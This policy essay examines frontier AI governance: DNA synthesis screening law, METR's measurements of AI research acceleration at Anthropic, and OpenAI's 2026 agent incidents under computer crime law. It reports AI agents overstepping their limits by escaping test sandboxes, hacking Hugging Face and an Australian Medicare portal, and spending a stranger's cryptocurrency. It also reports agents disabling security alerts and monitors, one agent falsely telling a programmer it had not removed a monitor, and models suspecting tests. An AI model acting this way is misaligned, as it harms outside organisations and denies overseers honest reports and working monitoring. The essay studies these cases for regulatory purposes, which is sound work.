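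*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, gives the clearest account of the policy. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must put every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) through NIST-verified screening. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

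Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance. NIST will now write the standards and test screeners and suppliers with red-team exercises. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says that the health department, working with the agriculture department, will keep a public list of qualifying suppliers.

A researcher who violates the policy can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy therefore has all five parts of a working regime, including the binding duty and the enforcement that Executive Order 14409 lacks.

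The policy's weakness is that its requirements apply only where federal money is involved, and someone who wants to make a biological weapon is unlikely to hold a federal research grant. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but the policy only encourages this. Suppliers with no federally funded customers have little reason to pay for screening.

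*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, gives the views of three American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes the policy, and hopes it will push suppliers to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it applies only in the US and covers only new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange old ones, but they don't have to.

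### The bills that would cover everyone

Congress could remove the dependence on federal money. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3741, on 29 January, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, also backs it. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to make DNA suppliers screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Suppliers would have to pass audits, and penalties could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the text, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*.

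A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the legislation.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also want mandatory screening of customers and sequences, and checks on who buys benchtop machines. They would have suppliers judge a sequence by its function in a living thing, and require technical safeguards that block sequences of concern.

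Support for a law requiring DNA synthesis screening is unusually broad. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for one, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The burden would fall on DNA manufacturers rather than AI companies, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too. If a manufacturer already screens its orders, a law would make its competitors pay for screening too.

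### Should biology be left to biology law?

If screening DNA orders works, a government might not need to add biology to its AI rules. The Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls synthetic DNA the "highest-leverage chokepoint" in the chain leading to a biological threat. Almost every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen depends on synthetic DNA, and only a few companies and countries supply the more complex genes.

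Screening DNA orders avoids several problems that AI law has no good answer to. Nobody has to decide how much uplift is too much, or run a trial with hundreds of beginners for each generation of models. Screening applies equally whether the customer used a chatbot, a Chinese open-weight model, Evo 2 or no AI. It also works years after a model's release, when a pre-release review can no longer help.

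Screening is also easier to test than a model's biology skills. NIST can place mock orders and count how many a supplier catches, which gives about as clear a result as a cyber range does. The Institute for Progress, which supports screening, estimates that about 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit funder of this work, wants more than 80% to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests.

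Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, welcomed the November policy on Sentinel Bio's behalf, but warned that technical advances have already made screening gene-length orders insufficient by itself. They are working on improvements and are optimistic about them, but accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped and that they might then have to give it lower priority. Sentinel Bio is starting a second programme on other physical controls, covering contract research companies, automated laboratories and live pathogens.

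Screening also happens at only one step in a long process. A chatbot can help a novice plan before the DNA order or rescue a failing culture after it, and the supplier sees neither. CSIS concludes that no single measure is enough and that model safeguards and DNA screening should work together. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) similarly recommends screening that can adapt, alongside model evaluation, disease surveillance and new medicines. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues go furthest. They assume that prevention will sometimes fail, and devote most of their report to detecting an outbreak, tracing its source and recovering from it.

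Both kinds of US law have limited reach abroad, but this may matter less for DNA than for models. People can copy a model's weights across the world in an afternoon, whereas a DNA supplier has to ship a physical product to each customer. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that if the United States makes screening a condition of selling there, foreign suppliers may adopt it to keep their American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives.

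On balance, the case for screening everyone's DNA orders is strong, however dangerous today's models turn out to be. Screening is a weaker reason to leave biology out of AI law, because it doesn't address the risk that comes from the advice models give.

Some controls could connect specialised biology models with the screening of DNA orders. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that hides a watermark in AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function. A DNA supplier that found the watermark would learn that the sequence came from a model whose developer uses watermarks. The supplier would learn much less from a missing watermark, because the design could have come from an open model that doesn't add one.

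## METR's assessments of autonomy and research speed at Anthropic

An AI company can train a model and set it to work on the next one without releasing anything, so there is no step outside the company, like a DNA order, where a government can intervene. A government needs measurements from inside the company to learn how much the model can do alone or how much it speeds up research. METR, the independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks in 2026 trying to make such measurements at Anthropic.

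### How long a task a model can finish

METR's best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR finds out how long a set of software tasks takes skilled people, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

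Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours and β is 0.7. A task that takes a person 2 hours is two halvings below the horizon, so the exponent is −1.4 and the model succeeds about 80% of the time. On a 32-hour task it succeeds about 20% of the time. It reaches 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less. At 8 hours it succeeds only half the time, so an 8-hour horizon does not mean the model can be trusted with a day's work. The 8 hours also refer to the person's working time, and the model may need much less.

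When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. For models released in 2025, the doubling time was about 3.5 months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, or roughly tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. Extrapolating that pace to June 2026 gives a best horizon of around 20 hours, but by then METR was struggling to measure the actual horizon.

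Testers can locate a model's time horizon only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. In April 2026, Lee (2026) warned that METR's chart of time horizons might soon be obsolete. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do, but it did not get one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone.

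METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. But this was a judgement, which also drew on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. A government whose law set a maximum time horizon would have had no score to compare with that limit.

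Longer tasks would help, but making them takes a lot of skilled work. If five experts each spend 200 hours on one task to establish how long it takes, a single point on the curve requires 1,000 hours. The tasks also cover only coding, as *METR Time Horizons* points out, and developers put disproportionate effort into coding. A model might have a long time horizon on software with automatic tests and a much shorter one on deciding which experiment is worth running.

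### Why staff surveys did not settle the matter

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was low, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that research might speed up a great deal before AI could do all of it.

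METR ran a larger survey of its own that month and tried to separate speed from value (METR, 2026). An engineer who uses AI to produce ten charts in an hour may honestly report a huge gain in speed, but the gain in useful work is much smaller if the engineer would never have bothered with nine of those charts otherwise.

The alternative was to look at whether Anthropic's models were in fact improving faster. That required data the company doesn't publish.

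### What METR examined in the autumn

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, and METR's only payment from the company was free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

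*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, figures on the pretraining and reinforcement learning stages of training and the computing power used in each, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. This let METR place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

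For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. For example, if scores had risen 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, progress would be 1.9 times as fast.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
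|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Brinsa explains that the 95% interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied that assumption, its estimates ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly triple the old speed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 might also make the later rise look bigger than it was.

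Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. Either would be a problem for a regulator, because the first would mean that part of the apparent acceleration at Anthropic is an error in the baseline, and the second would mean that developers' scores are not directly comparable.

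Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that testers can grade. They relied on the index and other evidence, some of which they could not publish. The result is much less informative about open-ended research, where deciding what to try next can be the hard part.

Including unreleased models strengthened the finding. Mowshowitz observes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, without a lasting change in pace. The internal models make that hard to believe, and adding the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An official who watched only public releases might still have been waiting for the trend to become clear.

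### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

A company can improve its models faster by hiring more people or buying more chips, neither of which counts as AI research acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. By October 2026, its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

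On the simplest reading, if progress had doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR called the attribution substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

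Employees also estimated their own gains in informal Slack polls, voting with emoji. According to Brinsa, in October they estimated on average that Anthropic's strongest internal model let them work about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The estimate doesn't necessarily contradict a doubling, since an experiment that takes ten minutes to set up may still have to wait a week for computing power.

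Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a rough way to connect the two numbers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Models improve through greater training compute and through better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers find new methods by combining their own labour with computing power for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally, then

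rate of new methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

and with the computing power held fixed, the amount of labour must rise by the square of the increase, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because a faster laboratory also uses up its easy ideas faster.

The agreement with the Slack polls is some evidence for Cotra's figure, but different weights for labour and computing power could have produced a very different one. The calculation is more useful for showing why a legal threshold of "twice as fast" should specify whether it measures individual work or improvement in models. If the polls are even roughly right, Anthropic's staff passed the threshold for individual work long ago.

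*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) stresses that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may matter more than the current speed, because a one-time doubling is easier to adapt to than one that leads to further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

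### The evidence the public cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose when Anthropic did so. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up. METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

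Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a description of which research steps AI has made faster would be valuable to a competitor. If it sped up the competitor's research too, publishing it would add to the risk METR was studying. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched McCandlish's own.

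But this reason for keeping details from competitors applies much less to a government body that can hold them in confidence. Mowshowitz, who would have liked fewer redactions, endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the full report. A statute could instead require that named officials routinely receive the unredacted version.

### Anthropic declares that it has met its threshold

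Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for AI research acceleration, separate from its weapons thresholds. As Cotra describes the version that took effect in July 2026, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating the work rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

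Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

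METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

At the start of November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended its prospectus again, saying it had determined that it had met the threshold. Its reasons were its overall pace and "what we expect from future models", not anything it had seen in current ones (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, since the system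 card is about a single model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading.

If METR's suspicion about July is right, the declaration came nearly four months late. At twice the old pace, a company makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in about eight months. Anthropic can reply that it had no clear evidence in July, and METR's own range of estimates supports this. But the threshold includes the word "expect" so that the company can act before the measurements are conclusive.

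The declaration created no duty under Executive Order 14409, whose coverage depends on cyber capability. Any new safeguards or reports the declaration calls for are commitments under Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had already changed this threshold since its previous report. The prospectus has more legal force, because US securities law can make a company liable to investors for materially false statements in it. That gives Anthropic a legal reason to describe its threshold accurately, but not to make its research safer.

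A prospectus is also meant to sell shares, and some investors will like a company whose research is speeding up, so the declaration was not clearly against Anthropic's interests. It would have been if it had automatically led to a pause or a government inspection, and a company facing those consequences might read the evidence differently.

### Why METR agreed that the misalignment risk was low

Besides research speed, the other autonomy risk is misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model doing important work pursues aims its developer did not intend. In the same August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

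Anthropic's report bases its case on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company would probably catch or limit most of the harmful actions a less thoroughly misaligned model might take. An argument of this kind can still hold if one part fails, provided the others are strong.

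Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or to how it trained the models to behave well. They wrote that Anthropic's report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

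They also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This fits with METR's practical experience. Its list of publications describes two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities each time.

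The review was fairly light. METR worked only from the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic has since offered better terms. Akinai (2026) reported in Japan, in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, that from 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and that it has no veto over their published risk analysis.

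METR's reason for agreeing that risk was low matters more than the agreement itself, because a safety argument that depends on limited ability gets weaker with each new model. In June, METR had been unable to set an upper limit on Mythos 5's ability. Two weeks after the October review, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at twice their former speed. If both findings are correct, the main argument for "low risk" is likely to weaken faster than it used to, and safeguards and evidence about the models' tendencies would have to replace it.

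### When a model suspects a test

Evidence about a model's tendencies is hard to get because models can recognize that they may be in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. Alignment evaluations give a model the chance to misbehave and record whether it does. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in one.

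Anthropic ran a test of this kind in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other files and systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
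|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November) | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to about 3% in five months is large, but Anthropic may have improved the models' behaviour only in tests. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. However, Opus 5.5 had almost the same low rate with less voiced suspicion, so the extra suspicion in Mythos 5.2 probably didn't cause the fall. This is some evidence of a real improvement, but it isn't conclusive because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6.

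A little arithmetic shows how much room suspicion leaves. The rate that testers observe is an average:

observed rate = a × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − a) × (rate when not suspicious)

where a is the share of cases in which the model suspects a test. Imagine 1,000 scenarios in which the model is suspicious in 960 and goes outside the sandbox in 31. If suspicion makes no difference, it will do so about 3% of the time in ordinary use. If it misbehaves only when it suspects nothing, all 31 cases fall among the other 40, and the rate in ordinary use could be 78%. Neither extreme is likely, and the 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests. But the observed average is the same in both cases, so it can't tell a regulator which one is closer to the truth.

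Suspicion can also distort a test in the other direction. A model that treats the whole scenario as fictional may take a stray password because no real person could be harmed.

### Why tendencies are harder to test than abilities

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into UK AISI's hardest cyber range, which proved that it had the ability to do so. A model can't fake that kind of success, so its reasons make no difference, and it hardly matters whether it detected that it was being tested. A model could fail on purpose, which would make a low score less reliable, but testers can at least offer it strong incentives, train it on similar tasks and see whether the score rises.

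If a model leaves the password alone in 300 tests, that shows it can behave well, but the risk depends on how often it will behave badly elsewhere. With 95% confidence, 300 clean runs rule out a violation rate above about 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. Even at that lower rate, a company whose agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day would see about ten violations daily.

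These figures also assume that the tests are a fair sample of real work, and evaluation awareness is a good reason to doubt that. Extra runs reduce statistical error but can't correct for an unrepresentative sample. Anthropic lists this problem among the limitations of its own assessment, along with the possibility that tendencies change suddenly as models get larger.

Misbehaviour in a test is much better evidence than good behaviour. Mythos 5 left the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, which showed that Anthropic's training had not reliably stopped this kind of action, even if some of those cases were harmless. A rule could reasonably require further safeguards after a result like that, but it shouldn't exempt a developer because its next model scored 3%.

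### What a legal trigger could rest on today

A law could use a time horizon as a minimum threshold, applying to any model that completes, say, half of all software tasks that take a person eight hours. Testers can establish this with the tasks they already have, without finding the model's upper limit. The leading models would probably all qualify. Like a low cutoff for biology, this threshold would create an ongoing duty for frontier developers but not for smaller ones.

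A threshold for research speed is attractive because it measures something closer to the danger, but a fixed limit of "twice as fast" would be easy to dispute. A developer could cite the estimate of 1.4, or the analysis that gave 1.1, to argue that it was below the limit, while a regulator could cite 2.9 to argue that it was above. The law would have to specify the index, the baseline period and the list of models in advance, and someone outside the company would have to check that the developer had included all its internal models.

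Putting the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic did with biology in 2025, would be more workable. The duty would then begin once a doubling was plausible, unless the developer could show that it had not happened. Under that rule, the duty would have applied to Anthropic by August at the latest, based on the wording of its private report. Some companies would take on duties because of noisy data, so the first duty should be fairly light, such as giving officials the full measurements and giving outside evaluators access.

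Either trigger has to cover internal deployment. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release is not an adequate way to manage risk. Anthropic's "Model 2" is an example. The company told Axios that this was one of many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, yet its employees used the model heavily for coding and other work. Without a planned release, such a model would never enter the access period in Executive Order 14409.

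Developers can fairly object to review before any internal use, because they train many experimental versions and a 30-day wait for each would nearly halt research. The date a model becomes available to most employees is a better starting point. METR used it at Anthropic, the company's access records can confirm it, and it excludes versions that only a few researchers use. A small team could still do a lot of research with a model before that date, so the rule would also need to cover models that run large parts of the training work, however few people have access to them.

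## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026 and the reach of computer crime law

METR had to estimate what Anthropic's models might do during internal use, but OpenAI's models overstepped their instructions many times in 2026 and sometimes broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. American law has a strong rule against breaking into computers, but Congress wrote it for human hackers, and some of the worst conduct at OpenAI involved no break-in.

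### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to recover a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, much as UK AISI does, and had tried to keep them off the internet.

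The models got out and searched for the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already generally available, played a smaller part. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

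Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI linked the alert to the intrusion the next day and disclosed the link publicly on 21 July. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the FBI already knew about the intrusion by the time OpenAI noticed it.

Earlier, in late May, a team inside OpenAI had seen agents accessing the internet and exchanging messages without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of these signals.

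The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cyber tests. It found that Claude models had entered the live systems of three outside organisations, two of which hadn't noticed. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a configuration error, which left some tests connected to the internet although the models' instructions said they were offline.

These cases weaken one advantage of cyber tests. A tester can safely let a model succeed against an imaginary company only if the model can't reach a real one, and that becomes harder to guarantee as models get better at hacking.

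### The Medicare breach

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health body. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

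Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching back through billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency's address for public tip-offs. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

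The delay therefore had three parts: up to 54 days before OpenAI knew, at least 29 more days before it told anyone in the government, and nine days inside the government. A legal duty to report incidents on discovery could have shortened only the second part.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. Three other government systems may have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

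The breach did far less damage than the one at Hugging Face, but it is more worrying in one respect, because the agent's task did not involve hacking. The models that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, whereas the Medicare agent had a research question that an ordinary analyst could have answered from published figures or reported as unanswerable.

### Nineteen published cases

On 7 September, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose an incident earlier in the year in which its agents took over a German wiki, reportedly making more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI replied that the case was similar to ones it had already shared, but also that it was "past time" to set standards for disclosure, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It published six more cases on 16 September, when it was also introducing a new internal process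 for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The cases dated from January to 6 October. Most happened in May or June, around the time of the Medicare breach, and came to light months later. OpenAI had added four cases that week and labelled two of them "critical". In one critical case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. In another case, which was not labelled critical, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned".

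The nineteen cases, out of billions of runs, are only those that OpenAI found and chose to publish, so they don't give the rate of misbehaviour. The wiki case shows that the company had been leaving out incidents it considered repetitive.

### The October monitoring cases

Four days after that count, OpenAI reported two cases from internal coding work. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts meant for the security team because it had treated an unrelated instruction not to send chat messages as permission. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor from a program it was working on, then told the programmer that it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off.

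Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have suffered harm. But the company relies on monitoring to discover other kinds of misbehaviour, and on its agents to answer honestly when staff ask them what they have done.

### Which rules applied?

If a cyber event means unauthorised access to someone else's computers, and an autonomy event means a model acting outside its authority without human direction, the incidents can be classified as follows.

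| Incident | Cyber event | Autonomy event | Cyber rule that might apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, June | Yes | Yes | Computer crime law |
| Hugging Face, July | Yes | Yes | Computer crime law |
| Weakened monitoring, October | No | Yes | None |

OpenAI recognises the distinction in its own policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control separately from cyber offence.

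The voluntary testing framework under Executive Order 14409 played no part in the first two incidents, because the agencies had until 1 August to design it. It would probably have made little difference to the Hugging Face breach, because the main model had no planned release. By October the framework existed, but GPT-6 Astra was already OpenAI's flagship product, and the order gives the government no role in what a company's agents do after release.

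### What Section 4 adds

Section 4 of the White House order is more forceful than the section on testing. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into or damage a computer. It names the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud, as well as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. 1030), the main federal law against hacking. The section has no capability threshold, so it covers a criminal using a mediocre open-weight model as well as one using the best model available.

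However, it creates no new offence, as Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) points out. A prosecutor still has to prove a crime under the older laws, and the phrase "anyone who utilizes AI" presupposes a person with a purpose. A thief who tells an agent to steal from a company's database plainly fits that description. It is much less clear that OpenAI used AI to break into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was using the AI to run a test when the AI broke in.

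### Who intended the break-in?

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing to Hugging Face, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". A state, however, would have committed the same acts intentionally.

The hacking statute's main offences require a person to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, to intend fraud, or to knowingly send harmful code and intentionally cause damage. No court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system, rather than a person, directly causes an intrusion.

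Cohen and colleagues, who advise companies on criminal law, think the most promising route is section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers someone who "recklessly causes damage". A company that turns off a skilled model's safeguards and leaves it some connection to the outside world has arguably ignored a known risk. That plausibly describes what happened, but it is harder to fit to the statute, because the provision also requires that the person "intentionally accesses" the computer, even if the damage is only reckless.

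The precedents have a similar gap. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers and did damage without further direction from him. In a 2021 case against Porsche, a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that had unintended effects on a customer's car. Both cases show that defendants can be liable for damage they didn't plan. But Morris wrote his program to spread to other computers, and Porsche chose to send its update to the car. OpenAI chose to let its models attack test software, but Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test.

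Alston & Bird distinguishes three cases. If a user tells an agent to hack, the user is responsible, as with any other tool. If the instructions are vague, the outcome depends on whether unauthorised access was a foreseeable result. If the agent does something that nobody could have anticipated, criminal intent is very hard to prove, though prior warnings or a deliberate decision not to look, known as wilful blindness, can change that.

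The Hugging Face case seems to lie between the second and third possibilities. OpenAI had asked the models to hack something, knew they were good at it, and had two warnings in the preceding weeks. But the leaders who dealt with an infrastructure problem in early July didn't know how significant the May observations were. A court would have to decide whether one team's observations count as the company's knowledge. The Medicare breach is closer to the third possibility, since a request to research medical spending doesn't suggest hacking, although the May warning came before it too.

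Something like intent appeared only in the models' written reasoning. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote that the action was "arguably unauthorized" and noted that the goal was still a solution. A note like that from a human employee would be valuable evidence. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes using an AI's reasoning the same way, by treating whatever the AI does as the company's own act and asking whether the AI had the necessary intent.

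This would close the gap and give companies more reason to prevent harm. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to reduce safeguards, because a written risk analysis can be a good defence against a charge of recklessness. Under no-fault liability, that analysis would be no defence, so a company would have to prevent the harm to avoid liability. But the proposal relies on inferring a model's state of mind from text that may not reflect how it reached its decision. It could also punish companies for keeping readable reasoning, one of their best tools for catching this behaviour.

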